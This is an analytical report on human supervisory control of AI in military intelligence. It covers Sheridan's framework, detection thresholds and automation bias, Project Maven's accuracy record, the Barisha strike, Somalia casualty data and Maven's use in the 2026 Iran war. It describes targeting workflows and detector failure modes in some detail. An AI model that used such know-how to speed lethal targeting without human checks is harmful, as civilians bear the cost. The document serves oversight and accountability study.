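# Supervisory control of AI in military reconnaissance and intelligence analysis

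## What supervisory control means in military intelligence work

In supervisory control, a person sets goals and limits for an automated system, watches it work and steps in when necessary. Engineers first developed the idea for spacecraft and later applied it to industrial plants, aircraft and air defence. The term now also describes much of what people do with AI in reconnaissance (gathering information about an area or an enemy) and intelligence analysis (establishing what that information means). AI systems search drone video for vehicles, sort incoming reports, warn of possible attacks and draft plans. People choose what the systems look for, check the results, and reject or correct them.

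Most of these programs are decision-support systems, which find, rank or recommend and leave the decision to a person. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) gives examples for different jobs. An air defender sees airborne objects that might pose a threat and the friendly units able to intercept them, while a logistics planner sees which units will probably run short of ammunition first. The person formally decides in both cases, but how much they decide in practice is harder to establish because the software has already filtered what they see.

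### The supervisor's five tasks

Supervisory control comes from Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who was looking for a way to control distant spacecraft. Commands from Earth can take minutes or hours to arrive, which is too long for anyone to steer by hand. Sheridan proposed that people on the ground set the goals while a computer on board handles the moment-to-moment control. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005), in *The Human Side of Automation*, a US Army primer on air defence, quote his later definition, in which operators are "continually programming and receiving information from a computer" that runs the task through sensors and machinery. The person's five jobs are planning, teaching, monitoring, intervening and learning.

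Suppose a unit wants to know whether the enemy is moving rocket launchers along a valley road at night. A drone circles overhead and sends back video. A detector, a model that marks chosen kinds of objects in images or video, draws a box around anything that resembles a launcher. Each box has a confidence score, which measures how strongly the model favours that label but does not necessarily equal the probability that the label is right. An analyst sits at the screen.

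During planning, before the drone takes off, the analyst and the commander decide what they need to learn from the flight, which stretch of road matters and what they will do if a launcher turns up. *Human Factors in Intelligence, Surveillance, and Reconnaissance* (Bakdash, Pizzocaro and Preece, 2013) drew on interviews with 14 US soldiers who had worked with reconnaissance on deployment. The interviews suggested that collection very rarely produces useful intelligence unless someone has stated beforehand what information the unit needs. The sample is small and predates today's detectors, which can search far more video than those soldiers could, but someone still has to choose what a detector should search for.

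Teaching, in Sheridan's sense, means giving the computer its instructions. The analyst draws the search area on a map, ticks "launcher" in a menu and sets the threshold, the score above which a detection appears on the screen. Teaching does not include training the model, which the developers finished long before. Monitoring then means dividing attention among the displays to see whether the system is working properly. The analyst looks at the boxes marking detections and the video around them to see whether the camera is still on the road, whether cloud has come in, and whether a launcher has driven past undetected.

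Intervening ranges from making a small correction to taking over. The analyst might delete a box the detector drew around a hay trailer, or add one around a launcher it missed under a tree. If blowing dust makes the detector mark every boulder, the analyst might switch it off and search by eye. Learning means using experience from one flight to improve the next. After three nights, the analyst may have learned that the detector confuses water tankers with launchers at dusk, and ask for the next flight to start later.

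Sheridan arranged the tasks in three nested loops, which Hawley and colleagues reproduce. In the inner loop, monitoring leads to more monitoring, since an odd detection prompts a closer look. In the middle loop, intervening leads back to teaching, and in the outer loop, learning leads back to planning. The middle loop matters a good deal in practice, because deleting the box round the hay trailer removes only that detection, and the next hay trailer will get a box too unless the analyst changes a setting.

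The list of supervisory tasks has varied. Sheridan (1984), in *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control*, counted six, with a separate entry for discovering that the system has failed or has finished. This task is difficult with a detector, because the screen shows no boxes whether the search has failed or the valley is empty. The same report distinguished decision aids from supervisory control, since a program that advises a doctor on a diagnosis doesn't control anything for the doctor to supervise. On that strict reading, much intelligence software falls outside the concept. The drone detector fits better, because it runs continuously under settings that the analyst can change, and the process under control is the search. Sheridan also diagrammed systems that combined decision aids and supervisory control in one computer, so applying the concept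 to intelligence work extends it only modestly.

Supervision gets harder as the number of machines grows. Cook and Smallman (2013), in *Human-Centered Command and Control of Future Autonomous Systems*, interviewed 27 experts on unmanned vehicles about the US Defense Department's plan to have operators of single vehicles manage several. They focused on monitoring and on intervening when problems arise, which they considered the most complex part of the job, and concluded that existing displays did not meet operators' needs even with a single vehicle. Fan-out is the number of vehicles one operator can supervise without neglecting any.

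### Four stages that designers can automate

Sheridan's tasks describe the person's share of the work. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) provides the standard scheme for the machine's share, dividing a task into acquiring information, analysing it, choosing what to do and acting. In the valley, acquiring means pointing the camera and keeping it on the road. Analysing means marking launchers in the video. Choosing might mean ranking the launchers by urgency or proposing a course of action, a candidate plan put before a commander. Acting means sending the report, redirecting a second drone or firing.

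Each stage has its own degree of automation, and Sheridan's ten-step scale illustrates the range. At the bottom, the computer offers no help. Halfway up, it suggests one action and carries it out if the operator approves. One step higher, it acts unless the operator vetoes the action within a limited time. At the top, it acts and ignores the operator.

A system can therefore be near the top of the scale in the first two stages and at the bottom in the last. The stages are connected only by the information that passes between them, so using software to detect launchers doesn't require anyone to let software fire at them. Designers also have reason to automate the last stage less, because a wrong strike kills people, whereas an analyst loses only a few seconds to a wrongly marked object. Parasuraman and his colleagues advised designers to weigh the automation's reliability, the consequences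 of failure, and the effects on the operator's workload, awareness, trust and skill. They were willing to give up some theoretical performance to keep the operator active. The Maven Smart System, the US military's best-known decision-support system, follows this pattern. It sends fire orders to artillery units automatically, but Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco note that a human must approve them first.

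A manual last stage protects less than it appears to. *AI Decision Support Systems* (2026), from the AI policy think tank IAPS, argues that such systems structure the decision before the human enters it, and that users under time pressure struggle to verify the recommendations. The first claim needs no experiment to support it. If the detector misses a launcher at the second stage, the commander never gets to decide about it at the fourth, despite having complete freedom there. How often this happens depends on the detector and on whether anyone still watches the video it leaves unmarked.

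### What people can set beforehand

Most of what people can decide before such a system runs falls into eight kinds of settings. Who controls each setting varies between armed forces and between products, so the last column gives a typical division.

| Setting | In the drone example | Who usually decides |
|---|---|---|
| Area | The stretch of road and the hours that the search covers | The commander assigns it; the operator draws it on the map |
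| Object types | Launchers and heavy trucks, but no cars | The operator, from the list that the developer trained the detector to recognise |
| Threshold | The score that a box needs before it appears | The developer supplies a default; the operator adjusts it, sometimes within a commander's limits |
| Alert rules | A sound when two launchers appear together | The operator |
| Ranking criteria | Launchers within range of friendly troops go to the top of the list | The commander states priorities; the developer turns them into a formula |
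| Permissions | Who may confirm a detection, and who may pass it to the artillery | The commander |
| Time limits | A detection more than ten minutes old needs a fresh look | The commander; the developer builds the timer |
| Forbidden outcomes | No detection inside a hospital compound may go forward as a target | The commander, with legal advisers; the developer builds the block |

The operator can change less than the word "control" suggests. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from an American advocacy group that wants the military to certify AI weapons before it buys them, argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system is in the field. Object types support this, since an operator can't use a menu to make a detector find a kind of launcher that its developers never showed it. The threshold is a partial exception, because an analyst can lower it during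 the flight to miss fewer launchers, though this produces more false alarms.

Commanders have more discretion than operators. CSET's *AI for Military Decision-Making* (2025), from a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends that commanders decide when, where and in what context their forces may use a decision-support system, and prepare those forces to change the software's settings as conditions and tolerance for risk change. This assumes that the people changing the settings understand them. Bakdash and colleagues describe some soldiers who rated their own knowledge of sensors as expert and others who admitted that they did not know what particular sensors could do, but should.

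### Approval, veto and error

A system has a human in the loop if it waits for a person's approval before it proceeds, and a human on the loop if it proceeds by itself while a person watches and can stop it. In the valley, the analyst is in the loop if a detection goes to the artillery only after they press "confirm". They are on the loop if a second drone turns to look at each detection unless they cancel within twenty seconds. If the analyst is distracted, the detection doesn't go to the artillery, but the second drone still turns to look.

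The right arrangement depends partly on the material. Schaffner (2016), in *On the Automation of Intelligence, Sensing, and Reconnaissance Systems in Low-UDR Operations*, contrasted radar that warns of incoming missiles with video from a drone. The radar is used to answer one narrow question from a few kinds of signal, and waiting for approval could be fatal, so people supervise it from on the loop. Drone video comes at perhaps 30 frames a second and raises open-ended questions, such as who the people in it are, what they are doing and why a truck has stopped. Schaffner concluded that computers could not cope with such material. Progress in AI has made that conclusion out of date, but his distinction still helps to show where checking is easy. An analyst can often tell from an image whether an object is a launcher, but usually not whether a convoy is preparing an attack.

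An override occurs when a person rejects, corrects or stops what the system has decided. It should catch two kinds of error, false alarms and misses. A false alarm is a detection of something that is absent or mislabeled, like the hay trailer. A miss is a real object that the system does not report. Precision, the share of reported detections that are correct, measures only false alarms. A detector that correctly marks one launcher and misses nine others still has perfect precision. Misses are also harder to override, because the analyst has no detection on the screen to reject.

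People also make errors through automation bias, which means relying on a system more than its accuracy warrants. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) separate errors of commission, in which the user follows wrong advice (reporting the hay trailer as a launcher), from errors of omission, in which the user does nothing because no alert came (overlooking a launcher in plain view because the system did not box it). In one of their examples, which involves no AI, the UK Post Office had a faulty accounting system, and 736 sub-postmasters faced wrongful prosecution because officials found mass embezzlement easier to believe than a software error. Kahn and colleagues conclude from case studies of cars, airliners and missile defence that a human in the loop cannot prevent all accidents.

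Algorithm aversion is the opposite error, rejecting a system's advice when following it would have been better. Horowitz and Kahn (2023) compare the two in national security in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. Research on automation bias suggests that people are often overconfident in AI, while research on algorithm aversion finds that they become more cautious as the stakes rise. Military intelligence combines high stakes with heavy workloads, so analysts could make either error. A count of overrides is therefore weak evidence of either one by itself. An analyst who rejects a third of all detections may be catching errors or discarding good warnings, and the only way to tell is to compare the detections with what was actually on the road.

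### Bainbridge's ironies

Even a conscientious supervisor may lack the means to supervise. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made the classic argument for this in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), writing about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. She observed that designers who think the operator unreliable automate everything they can and leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. Those tasks are mostly rare, hard cases, and the operator no longer has the routine work that used to provide practice.

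Skills fade without use, and people recall knowledge less easily when they seldom use it. They also acquire this kind of knowledge only by acting and seeing the result. An experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may therefore have become an inexperienced one by the time the automation fails, when the job demands more skill than usual. Bainbridge reported a worry that automated plants relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. The same could happen to image analysts. An analyst who spent years searching raw video knows what a launcher under netting looks like, but a recruit who has only confirmed the boxes a detector draws has seen mainly launchers that the detector can already find.

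Attention also fades. Bainbridge cited studies in which even highly motivated people could not stay attentive to a source where very little happens for more than about half an hour. Making them keep a log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A person monitoring a process also cannot take over at a moment's notice. Manual operators used to come into the control room a quarter to half an hour early to get a feel for the process, but someone who must step in suddenly has no time to do this.

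Bainbridge's most troubling point is that a plant installs a computer because it makes certain decisions better and faster than the operator, and then asks the operator to make sure the decisions are right. She called this an impossible task; the operator can judge only whether the results look acceptable. This problem is worse for some intelligence tasks than for others. An analyst can check a detection by pausing the video and looking at the truck inside the box, but nobody can do the same for a ranked list that software has compiled from thousands of reports, at least in the time a commander is likely to allow.

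She proposed alarms for rare events, a period of manual control in each shift, and simulator training in general strategies. She thought that the most successful systems, which seldom need a person to step in, might require the greatest investment in training. The drone unit could apply this by having analysts search part of the raw video unaided every day. That would preserve their skill and expose some of the detector's misses, but it would take up some of the hours the detector saves.

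Whether people really control a given system therefore has to be established case by case, by answering four questions. What could the operator or commander set beforehand? What could they see while the system ran, and did that include the raw material or only the system's conclusions? Who could override the system, how long did they have, and did an override change anything beyond the item in front of them? What happened when the system was wrong?

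## Project Maven: checking what a detector finds in drone video

Project Maven is a US Defense Department programme that began in April 2017 to search drone video with AI. At first, its detectors did little more than draw boxes around people, vehicles and buildings in footage that military analysts were already watching, and the analysts decided what to do with the detections. The programme later produced the Maven Smart System, a platform that combines many kinds of intelligence and helps to plan strikes.

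Most of the public evidence comes from one reporter, Katrina Manson of Bloomberg, and her book *Project Maven: A Marine Colonel, His Team, and the Dawn of AI Warfare* (2026). *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of the book, notes that the Pentagon classifies the programme's budget and that Maven has been exempt from freedom-of-information requests for years. Manson relied instead on hundreds of interviews. Many were with people who built or used the system, so their accounts of its failures are more convincing than their accounts of its successes.

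### Why the Pentagon began with video

Allen (2017), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* as the first detectors reached the field, reported that a team of analysts working around the clock could get through only a fraction of the video one drone's sensors recorded. Nobody looked at most of the footage. Much of the analysts' work was counting cars or people and typing the totals into a spreadsheet. AI experts had advised the Defense Department to start with a narrow problem that offered plenty of data, put no lives at stake and left room for occasional failures, and counting objects in drone video seemed to meet these criteria. Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, signed the memo that founded the project, and Colonel Drew Cukor, a Marine intelligence officer, ran it from day to day.

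In *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare*, an extract from the book, Manson disputes the idea that the stakes were low, writing that Cukor and his backers intended from the outset to use AI to target people and objects. Cukor also pushed the military to take barely tested systems into real wars, arguing that otherwise the systems would not improve and soldiers would not learn to trust them. But according to a review of the book in Inside Story, he held that humans should still make the final decisions about targeting and that the laws of war should apply to AI as they do to other methods. A detector's purpose affects how good it has to be, because counting one truck too many makes the count wrong, while the same mistake in a search for targets puts the truck's driver in danger if nobody catches it.

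### From labelled footage to a box on the screen

A detector learns from examples that people label by pausing the footage, drawing a box around each object and recording what it is. Allen reported that people had labelled more than 150,000 images for Maven's first training sets and that the team wanted a million by the end of January 2018. The team needed so many because a truck's appearance changes with the camera's height and angle, the image resolution and whether other trucks are crowded around it.

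In training, the detector produces its own boxes and labels for each image. The training program measures how far these are from the human ones and slightly adjusts the detector's internal numbers to reduce the gap. It repeats this over the whole collection many times. Developers then test the detector on labelled images that they kept out of training. The trained detector is good at recognizing the kinds of objects and scenery in its examples, but its results are unpredictable on anything else. *Point, click, destroy (2026)*, The Economist's review of Manson's book, reports that early versions labelled clouds as flying school buses and, in Afghanistan, mistook trees for people and rocks for buildings.

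On a live feed, the detector examines the video one frame at a time, and the software draws the boxes that score above the threshold. The analyst can confirm a box, relabel it (for example, from rocket launcher to fuel truck) or dismiss it. Kraus notes that Maven's early users generally saw the detections in the program they already used for drone video. They could therefore compare each box with the picture underneath it, which gave them about as good a view of the evidence as any supervisor of AI gets.

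The first users still hated the software. In December 2017, Maven's team took its detectors to Baledogle, an airbase in Somalia that US special operations forces used. Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that the boxes flickered. This happened because the detector processed each frame separately. If the threshold is 0.50 and a parked truck scores 0.54, 0.47 and 0.52 in three successive frames, its box appears, vanishes and appears again within a fraction of a second. The detector also marked everything it could find, whether or not anyone cared about it. The analysts soon stopped using the software and, by Kraus's account, the operators disconnected it.

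This overrode the whole system, but the analysts lost little because they had done the job by hand for years and could go back to searching by eye. Bainbridge worried about later generations of operators, who would lack that experience.

Maven's team then sent someone who knew drone analysts' work to sit with them and adjust the display. One question was whether to mark a person with an outlined box or a solid blob, which could hide a weapon on the person's shoulder. Opinion began to change during a live raid, when the detector marked someone hiding in bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen. Even so, Kraus reports that more than half of Maven's detections were wrong.

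A correction improves the detector itself only if it reaches the developers, who add it to the training data or change the software. Maven's developers sometimes did this quickly. In December 2017 UAS Vision carried a report on a trial with a small ScanEagle drone in the Middle East. The software identified objects correctly about 60% of the time after a few days, and about 80% after just over a week and several updates. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes a later case in which soldiers in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps noticed that a change in the weather had made an algorithm perform worse and worked with its developers to improve it. Both improvements depended on engineers being available to work on the software.

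Checking can also become perfunctory. Kraus quotes an officer who described agreeing with the algorithm in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." The officer may have been showing automation bias or looking at a run of obvious tanks. It is impossible to tell which from the pace alone, but the pace does limit how much checking the officer could have done.

### What a threshold costs the analyst

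The figures in this example are invented, but the arithmetic applies to any detector. A drone films 10,000 vehicles in a day, 50 of them military. With a lenient threshold, the detector marks 90% of the military vehicles and wrongly marks 2% of the other 9,950. With a strict threshold, it marks 70% of the military vehicles and wrongly marks 0.2% of the others.

| | Lenient threshold | Strict threshold |
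|---|---|---|
| Military vehicles marked | 45 | 35 |
| Other vehicles wrongly marked | 199 | 20 |
| Boxes to check | 244 | 55 |
| Precision | 18% | 64% |
| Military vehicles missed | 5 | 15 |

At the lenient setting, a 2% error rate across 9,950 non-military vehicles produces 199 false alarms, compared with 45 correct detections. If the analyst needs 20 seconds to check each box, the lenient setting takes 81 minutes and the strict one takes 18. The extra hour turns up ten more military vehicles, or one for about every six minutes of checking. The analyst also has to dismiss about four of every five boxes, which may make them quicker to dismiss a correct detection.

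The strict setting saves that hour but leaves 15 military vehicles without a box. The analyst can find them only by watching the rest of the video, which the detector was supposed to make unnecessary. For a commander about to send a convoy down the road, 15 missed vehicles could be far worse than an hour of tedious checking.

The lenient setting finds more only if someone has time to check all the boxes. In half an hour, the analyst can check 90 of the 244. If those 90 were picked at random, they would contain about 17 military vehicles, half as many as the strict setting yields in 18 minutes. Checking the boxes with the highest confidence scores first would avoid most of this loss. The right threshold therefore depends on the detector, how many analysts are available and how soon the commander needs an answer.

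Precision also depends on how common the targets are. If 5,000 of the 10,000 vehicles were military, the lenient detector would mark 4,500 of them and only 100 others, and its precision would be 98%. A detector can therefore perform very well on a training range full of tanks but give an analyst mostly false alarms over a city. A single accuracy figure does not show this problem. The lenient detector in the table classifies 98% of all vehicles correctly, but one that never marked anything would score 99.5%.

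### The published accuracy figures

The best-known comparison of Maven with people is in a February 2024 Bloomberg article by Manson. Soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank about 84% of the time, while Maven's accuracy was about 60%, and 30% or less in snow. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) reproduces the article's opening scene, from an exercise in the summer of 2020. An AI program picked out a decommissioned tank in satellite images, soldiers agreed that it was a tank, and the system then sent a message to a rocket launcher.

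Other figures are for different versions of the software in different places. They are secondhand, from reviews of the book and from Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), which summarizes a recent investigation that draws on the book.

| Version and place | Reported result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| First models, in unfamiliar terrain | Detection accuracy below 30%, at times below 10% | Bot Mutiny |
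| ScanEagle trial, Middle East, December 2017 | About 60% of objects correct, then about 80% | UAS Vision |
| Somalia, early use | More than half of detections wrong | Kraus |
| Models that worked in Afghanistan, tried in the Philippines | Success rate fell from 70% to 30% | *Point, click, destroy* |
| Ukraine, long after deployment began | Ten incorrect detections per square kilometre | *Point, click, destroy* |

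These figures measure different things, so they do not form a trend. The Somalia figure is about precision. If more than half of the detections were wrong, precision was below 50%, somewhere between the two settings in the invented example. The Ukraine figure counts false alarms by area, and at that rate searching a square ten kilometres on each side would produce a thousand. The tank comparison seems to be about recognising tanks that were really there, so a score of 60% does not show how often the software mistook other objects, such as barns and buses, for tanks.

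The falls in performance are more informative than the levels because they have a common cause, a change in what the video shows. In the Philippines, people appeared against dark green jungle instead of the dusty yellow ground in the Afghan footage. In Bateman and Manson (2026), *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, Manson recounts that when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the models were not yet adapted to snow, tanks or Ukraine itself. US officers asked the companies involved for better algorithms overnight, and the developers retrained the models on images of the long column of Russian tanks heading for Kyiv. A supervisor can respond to any change in season or terrain by checking more boxes and more of the unmarked video.

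Maven also sometimes outperformed people. *Point, click, destroy* describes an analyst who took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd who had walked into view just before a drone strike. When the team later ran Maven on the same video, it detected him in less than a second. The test shows how much time a detector could save when a civilian is in danger. But the team tested only one clip, chosen because a person had been slow, so the result cannot establish how often Maven would do better.

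Computer vision has improved a great deal since these tests, so 60% is not a reliable estimate for the detectors that US forces use in late 2026. No newer comparison with soldiers appears to be public. The military may well have better results, but outsiders cannot check them.

### The Barisha strike

One night in October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State. That night, two friends were driving a man named Barakat home through the nearby Syrian village of Barisha. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars and The Intercept, reconstructs what followed, using Manson's book as its source for Maven's role. Most US surveillance was trained on the compound, about 300 metres away. Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Helicopter fire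 killed both friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. Barakat lost his right arm and some of the use of his left hand. He told the US broadcaster NPR that the three had been on their way back from work at an olive press.

The detector succeeded by the usual measures, because it correctly reported a vehicle that the people watching had missed. The detection would have raised Maven's precision score. If Barakat's account is right, the error was in deciding that the men inside were a threat. That is a judgement about their intentions, which a label such as "vehicle" does not include. Allen had warned of this gap in 2017. He thought the stakes were low while AI only counted cars, but pointed out that the same video could help determine whether someone was taking part in hostilities and could lawfully be attacked.

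A human made the decision to attack, but Maven changed what the commander had to decide about. Without the detection, the vehicle might have passed unnoticed, or an observer might have spotted it a minute later and reported it with more or less context. In Somalia, Maven had also detected someone people had missed, who was hiding near a raid, and its supporters considered that their breakthrough. Whether such a detection protects soldiers or leads to the deaths of labourers depends on what people do between the alert and the order, and on how much time they have.

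The US military rejected Barakat's claim of harm. The Pentagon opened a second review after an NPR investigation but never released its results, according to Shabibi. Maven's role became public only with Manson's book, more than six years after the strike. Until then, outside investigators had no reason to ask what the software had shown the commander, or whether anyone had looked again at the video before the helicopters fired.

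### Somalia before and after December 2017

Shabibi's investigation also tried to measure Maven's effect over a whole campaign. Airwars has tracked alleged US strikes in Somalia since 2007, and the investigation compared the two years before Maven's arrival in December 2017 with the two years after. Bot Mutiny reports that alleged strikes rose from 64 to 153 and the minimum number of civilians killed from 25 to 79. Civilians were reported dead or injured in roughly one strike in seven before Maven and more than one in five afterwards.

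The increase in strikes accounts for most of the additional deaths. At the earlier rate of 25 deaths in 64 strikes, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. That explains about 35 of the 54 extra deaths, and the other 19 reflect deadlier strikes. The change from one strike in seven to one in five is weaker evidence than it looks, because it is based on only about 9 strikes out of 64 and about 31 out of 153. If every strike carried the same risk, a gap at least that large would appear by chance about a quarter of the time.

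The rise in strikes has an obvious explanation other than AI. In March 2017 President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". His administration loosened the rules for strikes there, which had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. It also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. Bot Mutiny reports that The Intercept names these changes and the wider use of private contractors as other factors behind the rise in deaths. The new rules were in force for about nine months of the "before" period, so it is not a clean baseline.

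The comparison is weaker still because the special operators in Somalia disconnected Maven's software soon after it reached the base in December 2017, so it could not have contributed to any strike for part of the "after" period. Nobody has published the date when analysts there began to rely on it.

The death counts are uncertain too. Airwars works largely from local reports and grades how well each is supported. An archived version of Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* put civilian deaths at 91 to 167 for the campaign since 2007, counting only incidents graded "fair" or confirmed by US forces. The investigation's two minimums add up to 104 for four years alone. The investigation must have included more weakly supported incidents or used revised records, and either could affect the counts for the two periods differently.

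Secrecy is the biggest obstacle to measuring Maven's effect on strikes. The military does not disclose which strikes used Maven, so nobody outside can compare strikes with and without it under the same rules and in the same months. The military may not always be able to make this comparison itself. The Independent's *'We want to use it for everything'* (2026) examined US air strikes in Iraq in February 2024 that killed a 20-year-old student, Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi. Weeks after the strikes, a senior official boasted that AI had helped to find the targets, but US Central Command later said that it "did not know" about AI's part in the strikes.

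Shabibi concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. This is a fair answer to the programme's advocates, some of whom predicted fewer civilian deaths. The Somalia figures don't show that Maven caused the increase either. Maven could have added to the number of strikes once analysts began to use it, since one of its aims was to find more targets faster. But the looser rules are the better-supported explanation, because they allowed strikes that the old rules would have forbidden.

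US Africa Command, which runs operations in Somalia, denied that many civilians had died. In February 2020, The Intercept (2020) reported the command's position that hundreds of air strikes and commando raids over more than a decade had caused two civilian casualties, a woman and a child killed near El Buur in April 2018. Airwars's highest estimate at the time was dozens of times higher. The 2026 investigation included no reply from the Pentagon. Palantir, which builds the Maven Smart System, replied that its technology was critical to deterring wars and protecting civilians, but Bot Mutiny's account of the reply includes no figures for Somalia.

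A similar count for today's detectors would be harder to make. *US Announces Two More Airstrikes in Somalia* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that Africa Command had acknowledged 106 strikes in the country that year by 3 December, and that it stopped sharing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025.

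## The Maven Smart System and the 2026 war on Iran

Video detectors are now one part of the Maven Smart System, which also handles the analyst's check of a detection, the commander's decision, the order to fire and the damage assessment. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) describes a platform that the US government owns and Palantir developed, and that combines intelligence reports, drone video, satellite images and maps. Officials say it processes about six million pages of text a day. Reading that much at two minutes a page would take 25,000 people working eight-hour days, so no staff could check the text the way an analyst checks a detection box against the video.

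### From a satellite image to a strike

Probasco's 2024 case study describes what happens after a satellite photographs a wood where enemy artillery may be hiding. The image reaches the platform along with data from other military and commercial sensors. An operator selects a detector to search the imagery, and the platform highlights the images worth reviewing. An intelligence analyst decides whether they show artillery. If they do, staff work out the exact location, establish whether the guns are a lawful target, decide how urgent they are and match them to a weapon. A request to strike goes up the chain of command through the same software. If a commander approves it, the order passes to a unit that can fire. Analysts later examine new images for damage and store their assessment on the platform.

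Without the platform, soldiers do most of this work by hand, which is slow and introduces its own errors. Every person in the chain can interrupt the process. Probasco describes two of the powers in the table below, switching off a detector and dismissing a target. The other powers are typical of these jobs.

| Step | Who handles it | How they can stop or correct it |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor data arrives | Collection staff | Ask for a newer image or a different sensor |
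| A detector searches the images | The operator who selected it | Switch it off or choose another |
| The platform highlights likely targets | Intelligence analyst | Dismiss or relabel a highlight |
| A strike request goes up the chain | Commander, with legal advisers | Dismiss the target or send it back for more evidence |
| The order reaches a firing unit | Artillery, ship or aircraft crew | Query the order or hold fire |
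| New images show the result | Analysts who assess damage | Report an error before the next strike repeats it |

People later in the chain usually see less of the evidence. The analyst looks at the image itself. The commander may see it too, but relies mainly on the analyst's conclusion. A ship's crew launching a missile at a building hundreds of kilometres away may have little more than its coordinates, so although they can hold fire, they are unlikely to notice an error in the intelligence.

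The platform also restricts data and changes its display according to a user's role or security clearance. This let members of NATO join an exercise in 2023 without seeing everything the Americans saw. The restrictions protect secrets, but they could also hide a reason for doubt from someone with the authority to act on it. It is not public which roles can see the age of the intelligence behind a target.

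### The Scarlet Dragon exercises

The 18th Airborne Corps, which the US Army keeps ready to deploy at short notice, refined the platform in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. These started with simulations and progressed to live fire at practice targets. Developers worked in 90-day cycles, each tied to an exercise that quickly showed whether their changes helped. Company engineers sat with the soldiers, teaching them the software and noting what frustrated them.

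In the best-known result, the corps used roughly 20 people to match the performance of the targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000 and which many consider the most efficient in US military history. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites Probasco's case study for a hundredfold cut in the time needed to target accurately, but the hundredfold difference in Probasco's figures is in the number of people.

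The exercises are good evidence that the software saves labour but weak evidence about mistakes. The comparison doesn't show that the smaller cell chose its targets as well as the larger one, because the corps was firing at practice targets while the 2003 cell worked in a war. The corps's commander, General Michael Kurilla, judged the project by how efficiently it targeted, and Probasco left out details of the system's performance because US forces were still using it.

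The Scarlet Dragon exercises do include some real supervision. One soldier initially said that AI for artillery didn't work. Soldiers grew more accepting with experience, but they still switched off detectors when they noticed the accuracy falling, and when bad weather was the cause, they got the developers to improve the detector. They could drop one failing detector and keep the rest of the platform, which was more useful than disconnecting Maven's software altogether, as operators had done in Somalia. But they had to notice the problem first. Soldiers can see snow on a screen, but they can't tell by looking at a database entry whether someone checked it last week or ten years ago.

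### What a thousand decisions an hour would allow

Army leaders hoped the platform would let firing units make 1,000 "high-quality decisions" an hour, counting both the targets they choose and those they dismiss. At that rate, twenty people working in parallel would have an average of 72 seconds for each decision, provided each target needed only one of them. A commander who had to review every decision would have 3.6 seconds for each, regardless of the number of analysts.

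If an analyst and an approving officer both review each target, they have to split the same 72 seconds. With 15 analysts and five officers, the analyst would have 54 seconds per target and the officer 18. The analyst could probably confirm in that time that an image shows a tank, but the officer could read only a short summary, not the reports behind it.

A cell could also divide its time unevenly. If 900 of the targets are simple and take 20 seconds each, the other 100 can get nine minutes each, long enough to compare an old satellite image with a recent one. The quality of the review then depends on how well the cell sorts the targets, because a difficult target that looks simple gets only 20 seconds.

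### A permanent programme

When Probasco wrote in 2024, the Scarlet Dragon version of the platform had no guaranteed long-term funding. By early April 2026 the Pentagon had decided to make Maven a programme of record, which gives it a lasting place in the defence budget, according to CSET's *Feinberg's new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as 'the cornerstone' for CJADC2* (2026). CJADC2 is a plan to connect the sensors and forces of all the US services and their allies.

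Access to Maven has widened quickly. In August 2025 the Marine Corps gave it to dozens of units, which could use it only on a network for secret material. Since 1 October 2026 every Marine command, including the reserves, has been able to use it on any network its personnel are authorized to use. Terrill reports that about 5,500 Marines used it in the month before a training summit in August, and that a Maven application has replaced the manual process for filing situation reports.

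The corrections in Scarlet Dragon relied on engineers working beside the soldiers, and it will be hard to give every Marine command the same help. The Marine Corps has put training materials online and encouraged each command to appoint someone to lead the platform's introduction. It provided access before it had published an implementation plan, which it said it would release separately.

### The first month of strikes

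The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that they hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help, and that the total reached 13,000 within a month. Defense Department officials said that U.S. forces used Maven to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior officials' statements that the Pentagon relied on the platform to identify the most important targets and to help choose the weapons.

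On the first day, forces hit a target about every 86 seconds on average. The 1,000 decisions an hour that the Army hopes for would be 24 times as fast, although the two rates measure different things. The strike count leaves out targets that staff considered and dismissed. It also doesn't show how long they spent on each target, since they can choose a fixed site such as a naval base months before a war.

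Steven Feldstein, a former US deputy assistant secretary of state, told O'Connor that operators had an "exceedingly small" window in which to review the intelligence, so mistakes would follow. He also warned that when software combines so much of the intelligence, a flaw in its design can have outsized effects. The concern about time applies most clearly to targets found during the fighting, such as a missile launcher about to drive away. For a fixed site, a lack of time is partly a choice, because commanders can check the site before they start the war or postpone the strike.

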